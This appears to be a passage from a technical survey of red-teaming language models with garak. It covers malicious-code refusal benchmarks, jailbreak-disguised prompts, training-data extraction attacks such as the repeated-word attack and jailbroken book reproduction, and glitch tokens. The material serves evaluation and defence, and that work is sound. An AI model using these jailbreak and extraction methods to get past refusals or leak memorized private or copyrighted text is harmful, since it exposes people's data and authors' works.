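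Despite gpt-oss-20b's perfect score on `Evasion`, its true failure rate could be as high as about 7% even if the 48 attempts were independent, which they probably weren't. The score also covers only plainly worded requests, since `malwaregen` does not disguise them.

### Refusal rates in published benchmarks

In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 320 requests for malicious code and rewrote each with 11 jailbreak methods to disguise it, producing 3,520 prompts. On average, the models refused 60.93% of the plain requests but only 39.92% of the disguised ones. Testing with plain requests alone would therefore overestimate how well these models resist a determined user.

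The form of a request also affects how often models refuse it. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 collections of malicious-code prompts, including RMCBench, which Chen and others published in 2024. They sent 473 prompts to 11 models. The models refused 40.36% of the time when a prompt described the program in words, and 11.52% of the time when it supplied code for the model to work on. The combined refusal rate was 28.71%, which implies that about 60% of the prompts were descriptions. With equal numbers of each type, the combined rate would have been about 26%.

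These models are more than two years old, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The older models did not refuse 71% of the benchmark's requests, but, as with garak, a response that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily working malware.

Another problem is that many collections mix requests for working programs with requests for explanations. As *Code as a Weapon* (2026) points out, a model that refuses to write a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types) may still explain how keyloggers work. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests for code and 10% of requests for explanations. It scores 50% on a collection with equal numbers of each, and 74% on one where 80% of the requests are for code. A model with the opposite refusal rates would also score 50% on the even collection, though it would comply with 90% of the requests for code.

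*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) tries to fix this by labelling 1,554 prompts as requests for either code or knowledge. Five language models judged each prompt, and the majority decided the label. The study measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. High agreement means the labels are consistent, but the models could still make the same mistakes. The study also does not establish whether models respond differently to the two kinds of request. If they don't, separating the requests will make results easier to interpret but won't change how models rank.

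### Running the code

Reading a response can show that the model refused, but often can't show that its code would do harm. RedCode, another benchmark in the review, tests code agents, which can run programs as well as write them. The larger of its two parts has 4,050 test cases, each of which gives the agent a risky instruction, in ordinary language or as code, and lets it act in an isolated sandbox. The cases cover 25 types of vulnerability in areas such as file systems and networking. Because RedCode checks what happens in the sandbox, it can distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. `AnyCode` would probably record a failed attempt as a success.

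The other part has 160 prompts that ask for harmful software from eight malware families. Each gives the agent a function outline and a description of what the function should do. RedCode scores the results with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. This is a better test than checking whether the agent produced any code, but antivirus programs are best at recognising malware that resembles known samples. They may miss a new program that works and flag a broken copy of an old one. They would also flag a file containing only the EICAR string, which is harmless by design.

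Some dangerous code comes from requests that no model should refuse. *Code as a Weapon* describes Innoc2Scam-bench, a set of 1,377 innocent-looking developer requests that can lead a model to produce harmful code. The model should complete these tasks safely, so a high refusal rate would be a fault, and a tester has to examine the code the model writes.

### Malicious requests and legitimate security work

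*Code as a Weapon* argues that coding models, and the agents built on them, should refuse malicious requests more reliably than general chatbots do, because complying with a single request can do more damage. A finished program is more useful to an unskilled attacker than an explanation. But security professionals also do much of their work with coding tools, and some of that work involves writing code that resembles an attack. A tool that refused everything suspicious would make it harder for them to find and fix vulnerabilities.

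Like AgentDojo's security scores, a refusal rate can't show this drawback on its own. A fairer test would add legitimate requests and report the refusal rate for each kind. Suppose one model refuses 95 of 100 malicious requests and 60 of 100 legitimate ones, while another refuses 90 and 5. The first is better at refusing malicious requests, but most security teams would choose the second. The legitimate requests need to resemble the malicious ones in wording and difficulty, or a model could score well by reacting to a few alarming words. They also need to include any evidence of permission that a real user would have, such as a contract to test a client's network.

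How much these distinctions matter depends on the application. The booking assistant has no reason to write programs, so `AnyCode` is a reasonable test of whether it keeps to its job, even if the code is harmless. For a coding assistant, the same detector is a poor test of whether it can distinguish a security team's request from a thief's.

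## Replay of training data

In Garak and AVID, a "replay attack" means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. The attacker has recorded nothing, unlike in network security, where a replay attack means recording a valid message, such as the radio signal that unlocks a car, and sending it again later. Software testers also replay old attack prompts on a new model to check that weaknesses they found in the last version have not come back.

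### How models memorize text

A model stores numbers, called weights, rather than files of its training documents. The weights determine how likely each token is to come next. If a passage appeared often in training, or has distinctive wording, the weights can make each of its tokens so likely after the preceding ones that the model reproduces the passage. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) lists three factors that make this more common: more copies of the passage in the training data, a larger model, and a longer piece of the passage in the prompt.

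*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a text as memorized when someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. The paper uses "extraction" for cases where a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy, and "regurgitation" for any case where the model produces one, whatever the user intended.

Memorization can expose private data. Rijo reports that in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and others generated 1,800 candidate passages with GPT-2 and confirmed that more than 600 came word for word from its training data. Some included people's contact details. If the travel company trained its booking assistant on old customer emails, the assistant might reveal someone's home address to a stranger. Memorization also matters for copyright, because a model may reproduce books and articles that its developer had no licence to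 copy. It can also make tests of ability unreliable, since a model trained on the questions can answer from memory.

An application can reproduce a document it never memorized if it fetches the document from the web while answering. A replay test on a finished product with web search may therefore record failures that are not evidence about the training data.

### Extraction and membership inference

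Membership inference tests only whether a particular document was in the training data. Extracting a long, distinctive passage from the document also shows this, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. However, a document that was in the training data cannot always be extracted, since the model may retain almost none of its wording.

Most membership tests check whether a text is unusually predictable to the model. These tests work poorly on language models. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2024 in which they did little better than chance, partly because developers train on enormous datasets and go through them only a few times.

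Garak's replay probes combine the two aims. The documentation describes them as attempts to reveal whether a document was in the training data by making the model replay an excerpt. AVID describes the New York Times completion probe as a way to find out whether a document was used in training, but describes the Harry Potter version, which works the same way, as an attempt to extract training data. The distinction affects how to interpret a result, because a single correct word might suggest that a document was in the training data but hardly counts as a leak.

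### The name cloze

The method behind garak's probes comes from *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023), a study of which novels OpenAI's models had been trained on. The researchers used a cloze test, in which the model fills in a word missing from a passage. They took 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name and no other names. They removed the name and told the model to guess it.

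The names are very hard to guess from the passages alone. One of the researchers tried and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the collection, would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 got 98% right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% for the first Harry Potter novel and 57% for *1984*.

Most books had far lower scores. GPT-4 averaged 24.4% on classics published before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% on bestsellers and 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside the US and the UK. Books with more text on the open web tended to score higher. The rank correlation between a book's score and its number of Google results was 0.74 for works published before 1928 and 0.37 for later works. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both the scores and the number of results, because a popular book also appears in more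 datasets and more quotations.

Chang and colleagues could check one result against known training data. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored almost zero on nearly every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Its developers had trained it on a collection described as free books by unpublished authors, and Chang and colleagues found the novel in that collection.

When GPT-4 guessed wrong, it was more likely to give a name from a book it had memorized than one from a book it hadn't. Some correct answers could therefore come from a tendency to give famous names, though the 0.6% baseline suggests that this would seldom produce the right name.

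### Garak's cloze and completion probes

Garak's `leakreplay` module contains a cloze probe and a completion probe for each of four sources: Harry Potter, other literature, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Each probe has a full version and a shorter one, for a total of 16. Only the eight shorter ones run by default.

Suppose a novel contains this invented passage: "The last ferry had gone when Isaura reached the pier with an empty birdcage. The ticket seller looked at the cage, then at the clock, and went back to her crossword." The cloze probe would remove "Isaura" and ask for the missing name. The rest of the passage gives no clue to the name, so a model that answers "Isaura" was probably trained on the text, and garak would record the answer as a failure.

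A completion probe would give the model the opening, up to "reached the pier with", and check whether it continues with "an empty birdcage". The detector, `StartsWith`, ignores capitals but requires the answer to begin with the expected text. A model would therefore pass if it wrote "Here is the next part" before reproducing the sentence perfectly, wrote "a birdcage with nothing in it", or refused because the text might be in copyright.

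The table gives five results from AVID's 2026 scans, starting with the `GuardianCloze` record for Kimi-K2, which AVID (2026) scores at 66.7.

| Test | Model | Passed | Attack success rate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guardian*, cloze | Kimi-K2 | 6 of 9 | 33.3% | AVID R0170 |
| *New York Times*, cloze | rnj-1 | 30 of 32 | 6.3% | AVID R0688 |
| Harry Potter, completion | Kimi-K2 | 29 of 30 | 3.3% | AVID R0177 |
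| *New York Times*, completion | Kimi-K2 | 30 of 30 | 0.0% | AVID R0175 |
| Literature, completion | rnj-1 | 253 of 256 | 1.2% | AVID R0687 |

Completing a passage is harder for a model than filling a gap. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each token right, it will fill a one-token gap 90% of the time, but produce ten correct tokens in a row only 35% of the time and 50 in a row about 0.5% of the time. Chatbots also tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it, which the `StartsWith` detector counts as a pass. Both effects push completion pass rates towards 100%, even for a model that has largely memorized the text.

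The format of the test does not fully explain the results, since rnj-1 passed nearly all its cloze items. The rows also use different texts, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the source. Kimi-K2 failed three of only nine *Guardian* items, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Those three answers may not show memorization, because news articles are mostly about well-known people, and a model that knows who held an office can often supply the name without having read the article.

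### What a correct answer proves

A model can also learn a name from summaries, reviews and quotations on the web rather than from the book itself, just as anyone who has seen the films could name a boy with a scar on his forehead and a pet owl. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found a clear example of text learned elsewhere. Microsoft did not train its model Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, yet the model could reproduce text from four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included passages Coates quotes from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which were very likely in the training data from other sources.

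To measure how often a test gives false alarms, a tester needs a baseline of similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as books published after its training ended. AVID's `leakreplay` records have no such baseline. Ravichander and colleagues used one to evaluate a more general cloze test, which removes words that are hard to predict from their context rather than only names. They used a small model, BERT, to pick out these words, removed them one at a time, and asked a larger model to restore them. They counted a passage as memorized if the larger model restored at least two.

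The test used about 8,000 passages, roughly half from popular books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. The baseline was to ask the model to continue each passage and measure how much of its answer matched the original. In the table, a flag is correct if the passage came from a popular book, so flagging every passage would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.8%.

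| Test | GPT-4: precision / recall | GPT-3.5: precision / recall | Llama-2-70B: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 56.8% / 63.6% | 53.3% / 69.7% | 53.2% / 34.7% |
| Restore names | 82.2% / 75.3% | 83.1% / 47.2% | 75.8% / 29.6% |
| Restore improbable words | 81.9% / 61.8% | 75.8% / 11.7% | 64.9% / 8.5% |

The cloze tests are much more precise than continuation, but they still give many false alarms. Judging by GPT-4's figures for names, the test flagged about 16% of the passages from books GPT-4 could not have read. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may also overstate the method's accuracy, because the two groups of books differ in age and fame as well as in whether the models had seen them.

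The method did worse on news. The test used 100 articles that the *New York Times* had submitted in its lawsuit against OpenAI as examples of memorized text, and 100 CNN articles published after the models were trained. On GPT-4, the version of the cloze test that found the most *Times* articles flagged 44 of them with a precision of 64.7%, which means it also flagged 24 CNN articles. Removing words that other small models could guess raised the precision to 70.0% and reduced the false alarms to about six, but the test then flagged only 14 *Times* articles. A correct answer about one news article is therefore weak evidence that the article was in the training data.

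Tests for benchmark contamination have the same problem. When Ravichander and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on a set of expert science questions, the share of improbable words it could restore rose from 17% to 90%, so the method can detect heavy contamination. But the model restored the first 17% when it had probably never seen the questions. In ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, GPT-4 restored 23% of such words. After the researchers removed the easily guessed ones, it restored seven of the remaining 51, which they call slight evidence of contamination. One of their examples is "photosynthesis" in a question about what a process produces, which a good pupil might also guess.

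Testers get better evidence if developers let them see the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. On Llama-2-70B, one membership test that uses these probabilities reached 99.5% precision on the book passages, though it found only 10% of the passages from popular books. Testers cannot see these probabilities for most commercial models.

A pass is even weaker evidence that a text is absent from the training data. By May 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no longer reproduced the *Times* articles exactly, which Ravichander and colleagues attribute to further training or output filters. Neither would remove the articles from the original training data.

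### The repeated word

Filters and refusals also failed to hide memorized text in an earlier attack on ChatGPT. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told the chatbot to repeat a single word forever. It did so for a while, then began producing other text, most of it nonsense but a small fraction copied directly from the training data. Chat training had apparently suppressed the model's earlier tendency to continue documents, and the repetition restored it.

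The attack made ChatGPT produce training data 150 times as often as in normal use, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). The researchers did not know what OpenAI had trained the model on, so they counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection of web data. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters long.

In December 2023, the technology site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun blocking such requests and warning that they might violate OpenAI's content policy or terms of service. This closed one route to the memorized text but did not remove it from the model. The attack is now three years old and mainly of historical interest, though garak's `divergence` module still tests for it.

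### Whole books in open-weight models

The repeated-word attack gave no control over which text came out. Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a particular book a particular model had memorized, which matters more to an author. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers, including Meta, had used for training.

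Their method moves through a book ten characters at a time and takes a 100-token sequence at each step. The model receives the first 50 tokens, and the researchers calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the text before it. A product of 50 such numbers is normally tiny, so even a p of 0.1%, the lowest that Cooper and colleagues count as extraction, means the model gives nearly every token a high probability. Getting the exact text would take about 1,000 attempts on average at a p of 0.1%, and two at 50%.

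The researchers checked the threshold on a novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished gathering data for Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no sequence in the book reached a trillionth of the threshold. The method therefore seems very unlikely to count a chance match as memorization.

The next table shows how much of two novels is in sequences that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability. One of them, *Sandman Slim*, is by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his books.

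| Model | Novel | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | First Harry Potter novel | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | First Harry Potter novel | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | First Harry Potter novel | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

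All three models were trained on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, but the book left so little trace that a replay test would probably not detect it. Averages can also hide heavy memorization of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of sequences drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorized nearly all of *1984*. Harry Potter is therefore a good choice for a probe meant to catch memorization, but a poor guide to how much a model has memorized overall.

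These percentages describe short passages, and anyone extracting a book this way would need a copy of it to supply the prompts. Cooper and colleagues needed only the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel to get Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. They controlled how the model chose each token, which users of commercial chatbots cannot do.

The probabilities also understate extraction, because a sequence with one changed comma counts as a miss. In a follow-up, *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report significantly more extraction when they also count near-exact copies. Garak's completion detector also misses near-exact copies.

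### Whole books from commercial models

Refusals and filters in commercial models should make whole books harder to extract. To test these safeguards, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. If a model did, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak on them. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

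These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of book reproduced | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the requests for more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these figures, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and report the best single runs. GPT-4.1's figure of 4.0% is low mostly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, so the model had memorized more than the first procedure extracted.

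The novel is also an extreme case. The team tried 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of which, the Harry Potter novel and *1984*, are in copyright in the US. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue its opening.

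They notified the four companies on September 9, 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since released newer models, and the results cannot show how much training data those models would reproduce.

Heikkilä (2026), in *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*, reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak impractical for normal users and more effort than buying the book. Google, OpenAI and xAI did not respond to her requests for comment. Anthropic's point is fair as far as piracy goes, and Ahmed and colleagues agree that there are easier ways to pirate a book. However, the point does not apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which needed no jailbreak.

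Anthropic also said that its model learns patterns and relationships between words and does not store copies of specific datasets. Google made a stronger claim in 2023, telling the US Copyright Office that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model. Both descriptions are accurate about the form of storage, since the weights contain no file of the novel, but a pattern specific enough to generate 95.8% of a novel functions as a copy.

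Refusals do not remove memorized text from a model. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) found that fine-tuning on an ordinary writing task made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

### How often users see memorized text

A determined tester can extract far more than an ordinary user is likely to see, and the companies stress ordinary use in court. The *New York Times*, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked a judge to rule in their favour before trial in September 2026. Rijo reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word reproduction, a rate of 0.00012%. The *Times*'s own expert put the rate for its articles at 0.00011%. For books, OpenAI puts the rate at 0.00007% of conversations at most, with typically "a few dozen words"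 reproduced.

The agreement between opposing experts makes the low rate credible, but the rate depends on which conversations they counted. Most people who use ChatGPT are not asking about a particular news article, so nearly all of those 20 million conversations were unlikely to prompt the model to reproduce one. At a rate of 0.00012%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still reproduce text about 120 times a day.

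Using a looser measure, Microsoft found that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot assistant shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*. That is 0.73%, about 6,000 times OpenAI's rate. This does not show that Copilot repeats training data 6,000 times as often, because sixteen shared words might be a quotation that appears in many places, and Copilot can copy text from a page it has just retrieved.

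The publishers' experts also attacked the models with more than 250 million prompts. They got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and these copies contained on average less than 4.4% of each work. Some of the models were not available to the public.

Filters further complicate the count, because they reduce how much memorized text users see without changing what the model has memorized. In March 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million outputs that ChatGPT had generated before the company installed a filter against regurgitation.

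*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled on the September requests by November 2. In November 2025, a German court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its model had memorized song lyrics, and OpenAI appealed. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. They call that outcome unsatisfying as policy, although Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases. Under that rule, J. K. Rowling would have a much stronger case than Kadrey, although both authors' novels were in Books3.

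## Names and rare strings that trigger wrong behaviour

A name with no hidden instruction in it can still make an application fail. Suppose a customer with an unusual surname uses the travel company's booking assistant. The assistant may put a different surname on the booking because the model mishandles a token in the name. If an employee asks who the customer is, the assistant may invent a career because the model has no information about the person. The reply may also stop partway through the name because a filter outside the model blocks it. A tester who records all of these as "failure on a name" doesn't tell the developers whether to look at the vocabulary, the model's knowledge or the surrounding software.

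### How a username becomes a glitch token

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, works from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, and often from different text. A string can therefore enter the vocabulary and then hardly occur in training:

1. The developers run an algorithm called byte-pair encoding on a sample of text. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often, adding each merged piece to the vocabulary. A username that appears often enough becomes a single token.
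2. They train the model on another collection of text, which leaves out most of the pages where the username appeared.
3. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The model learns what a token means from the text around it, so the username's embedding never acquires a useful meaning.
4. A user types the username. The tokenizer turns it into one number, and the model looks up the meaningless embedding. The model can't fall back on the spelling, because it never receives the letters.

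Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the problem by accident in GPT-2 and GPT-3. While grouping tokens by their embeddings, they kept finding the same odd strings near the centres of the groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these strings, it returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". (The space at the start is part of the token.) A GPT-3 model responded to others with evasions, insults and unrelated words.

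They then had the GPT-3 model repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It got a few thousand wrong, and a second check with ChatGPT reduced these to 374. Rumbelow and Watkins judged about 133 of them "truly weird". Many of the other 241 were fragments that the model completed into familiar words, such as "ysics", which it repeated as "physics". Their published list has 141 candidates.

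Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, which would be enough to put their usernames in the vocabulary. Comments containing only a number are also obvious candidates for removal from training data. The link to r/counting might also explain why ChatGPT turned one username into a number. But OpenAI had not released its training data, so nobody outside the company could confirm the explanation.

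### Detecting under-trained tokens

Later researchers could test the explanation on open models. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a method that finds likely glitch tokens from a model's weights. It sets aside incomplete characters and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text, then ranks the rest by their embeddings.

Many models have one set of embeddings for reading tokens and another for writing them. Training often includes weight decay, which gradually shrinks the model's numbers, so the reading embedding of a token that never occurs ends up close to zero. Other models use a single set for both purposes. For these, the method takes u, the average embedding of tokens known to be unused, and measures how far each token's embedding e points away from it:

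distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero suggests that the model rarely or never saw the token in training. Finally, Land and Bartolo prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it even a 1% chance of appearing where it should.

They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training data is public. The method's rankings closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary, the 2% shortlist included about nine in ten of the tokens that failed.

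Their comparison of models supports the idea of a mismatch between the two bodies of text. They confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, and 178 in OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data. They confirmed 67 in the largest GPT-2 model and 200 in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

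Under-trained tokens can also arise without mismatched data, because byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces of a long token, and these may almost never occur by themselves. For example, " TheNitrome" is left over from " TheNitromeFan". A single unusual document can also create such tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several in the coding model StarCoder2 to one file that repeated a long string of placeholder text. In most models, severely under-trained tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

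### Glitch tokens in recent models

The most extensive recent count is far higher. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including several released in 2026. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. If the model failed any of these tasks, they classed the token as a glitch token. The table shows the results for seven of the models, converted into shares of the vocabulary.

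| Model | Vocabulary | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
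| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues found 11,733 tokens that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat. This difference does not show that the problem has become worse since 2024, because the two studies used different tests. Tang and colleagues counted a token as a failure after one wrong answer, whereas Land and Bartolo tested only a shortlist and required the right answer to be very unlikely. Many of the additional failures may resemble "ysics", which Rumbelow and Watkins classed as merely confusing.

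The counting task further broadens the definition of a glitch token. On average, about a fifth of the glitch tokens failed only that task. Tang and colleagues argue that these failures come from particular tokens rather than a general weakness at counting, because each model counted correctly for at least 80% of its vocabulary. But vocabularies contain many short tokens, which are easier to count, so a general weakness could produce the same pattern. The team also switched off reasoning for the Qwen models, which might have spelled and counted better with it.

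Although the two Llama models share a vocabulary, the 8B model has 22,026 glitch tokens and the 70B model has 15,878. The tokenizer therefore determines which tokens might cause trouble, but some models learn to handle more of them than others.

Tang and colleagues also found strong evidence that the tokens themselves cause most of the failures. They replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model, and 85.1% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tasks. In one example, a model described "fortawesome" as a fort-building game, but with the replacement tokens it correctly described an icon library.

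Preventing the tokenizer from forming glitch tokens worked less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fixed 37% of them but raised the overall share of glitch tokens from 17.2% to 18.9%, because the tokenizer has to form some glitch tokens before it can form longer, normal ones. In Qwen's tokenizer, for example, "Infrastructure" depends on "rastructure".

The evidence on commercial models is anecdotal. Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-5 report is convincing, since the model replaced an Abkhaz word with an unrelated Malayalam one when asked to repeat it. The GPT-6 report is a user's complaint about endless repetition, which can have other causes. The Claude report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), describes a different fault, in which an ordinary unfinished phrase made Claude continue the user's prompt instead of answering it.

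### Garak's glitch probes and davidjl

Garak tests a fixed list of glitch tokens rather than searching for a model's own. According to garak's documentation, its `GlitchFull` probe uses the list that Rumbelow and Watkins published in 2023, and the shorter `Glitch` probe uses 100 strings from it. Both prompt the model to repeat a string, in six slightly different wordings, and the detector records a failure if the string is missing from the answer. Twenty-four of the listed strings are control characters, which an application may remove before they reach the model, so some failures may have nothing to do with glitch tokens.

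Another probe, `Davidjl`, tests a single username. Willison (2023) describes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* how GPT-4 misread it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The name may come from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts on r/counting. Across four prompts, the model has to repeat the name, count its letters, compare it with "jdl" and explain who or what it refers to.

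The scoring of the comparison appears to be backwards. The two strings are different, so the correct answer is no, but garak's documentation lists "yes" and "are identical" among the expected answers. The detector records a failure when every expected answer is missing, so it fails a model that answers only "No" and passes one that wrongly answers "Yes". The last question has a similar problem, because a model that says it doesn't recognise the name fails unless it also repeats the name. A model that reads the username perfectly could therefore fail half of the prompts.

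Even with correct scoring, these probes would lose most of their value when a developer changes the tokenizer. A new tokenizer will probably split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into several common pieces, which the model can easily repeat. The model then passes, even though the new vocabulary may contain thousands of glitch tokens missing from the old list. Land and Bartolo saw this when they used Claude 2's tokenizer to pick out suspicious strings. Some of the strings confused Claude 2.1, but none affected the Claude 3 models, which use a different tokenizer. They also found new glitch tokens in GPT-4o's new tokenizer, some apparently from Chinese advertisements.

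The glitch token " davidjl" still caused errors in GPT-4 after OpenAI had replaced GPT-3's vocabulary. A commenter on *The Spelling Miracle* recalled it as the only old glitch token that did. Tang, Qi and colleagues report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026) that safety problems caused by glitch tokens carried over to models with other tokenizers.

All three probes are off by default, which may be why AVID has no results for them. To get a useful result, a tester needs to make a new list from the target's own vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's method does this automatically for models with public weights. If the model is closed but its tokenizer is public, a tester can still send it every token, which takes a few hundred thousand requests.

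### Invented biographies of Riley Goodside

A model can repeat a name perfectly while having almost no information about the person. Riley Goodside, who publicised prompt injection in 2022, is a prompt engineer, a specialist in writing instructions for language models. When people asked earlier models who he was, the answers were often guesses. Examples in Garak's documentation include a female Canadian country singer and an actor from Los Angeles.

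A model produces such an answer in the same way as a correct one, by predicting likely text. A biography is likely to follow a question about a person, and if the model has learned few facts about that person, it may fill in details that would suit someone with a similar name. Training the model on more text about the person might fix this, and so might training it to admit when it doesn't know, but changing the tokenizer would not.

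Garak's `WhoIsRiley` probe has six prompts, some phrased as questions and others as the opening of a biography. AVID (2026) records that gpt-oss-20b passed all six. The table compares it with three other models.

| Model | Passed, of 6 | Attack success rate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6 | 0.0% | AVID R0315 |
| Kimi-K2 | 6 | 0.0% | AVID R0156 |
| LFM2-24B | 5 | 16.7% | AVID R0571 |
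| gemma-3n | 4 | 33.3% | AVID R0483 |

According to garak's documentation, the detector, `RileyIsnt`, searches for whole words that suggest Goodside is Canadian, a woman or a singer. It doesn't check the facts, so an answer that calls him an actor from Los Angeles would probably pass, even though the probe's documentation gives this as an example of the error. An answer that calls him a footballer or a judge would probably pass too, as long as it used male pronouns. An answer that correctly says he is not a singer could fail.

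A perfect score therefore shows only that the model avoided one kind of false biography. gpt-oss-20b and Kimi-K2 may have identified Goodside correctly, answered that they didn't know who he was, or made up something else, and the totals don't distinguish between these outcomes. Six answers are also too few to rank the models.

The probe becomes less useful as Goodside becomes better known, because a model can learn the facts about him and still invent facts about other people. A broader test would ask about many little-known people, along with made-up names for which the only right answer is that the model doesn't know. Someone would then have to check each answer against reliable information, which is much harder than searching it for a few words.

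### The names that stopped ChatGPT

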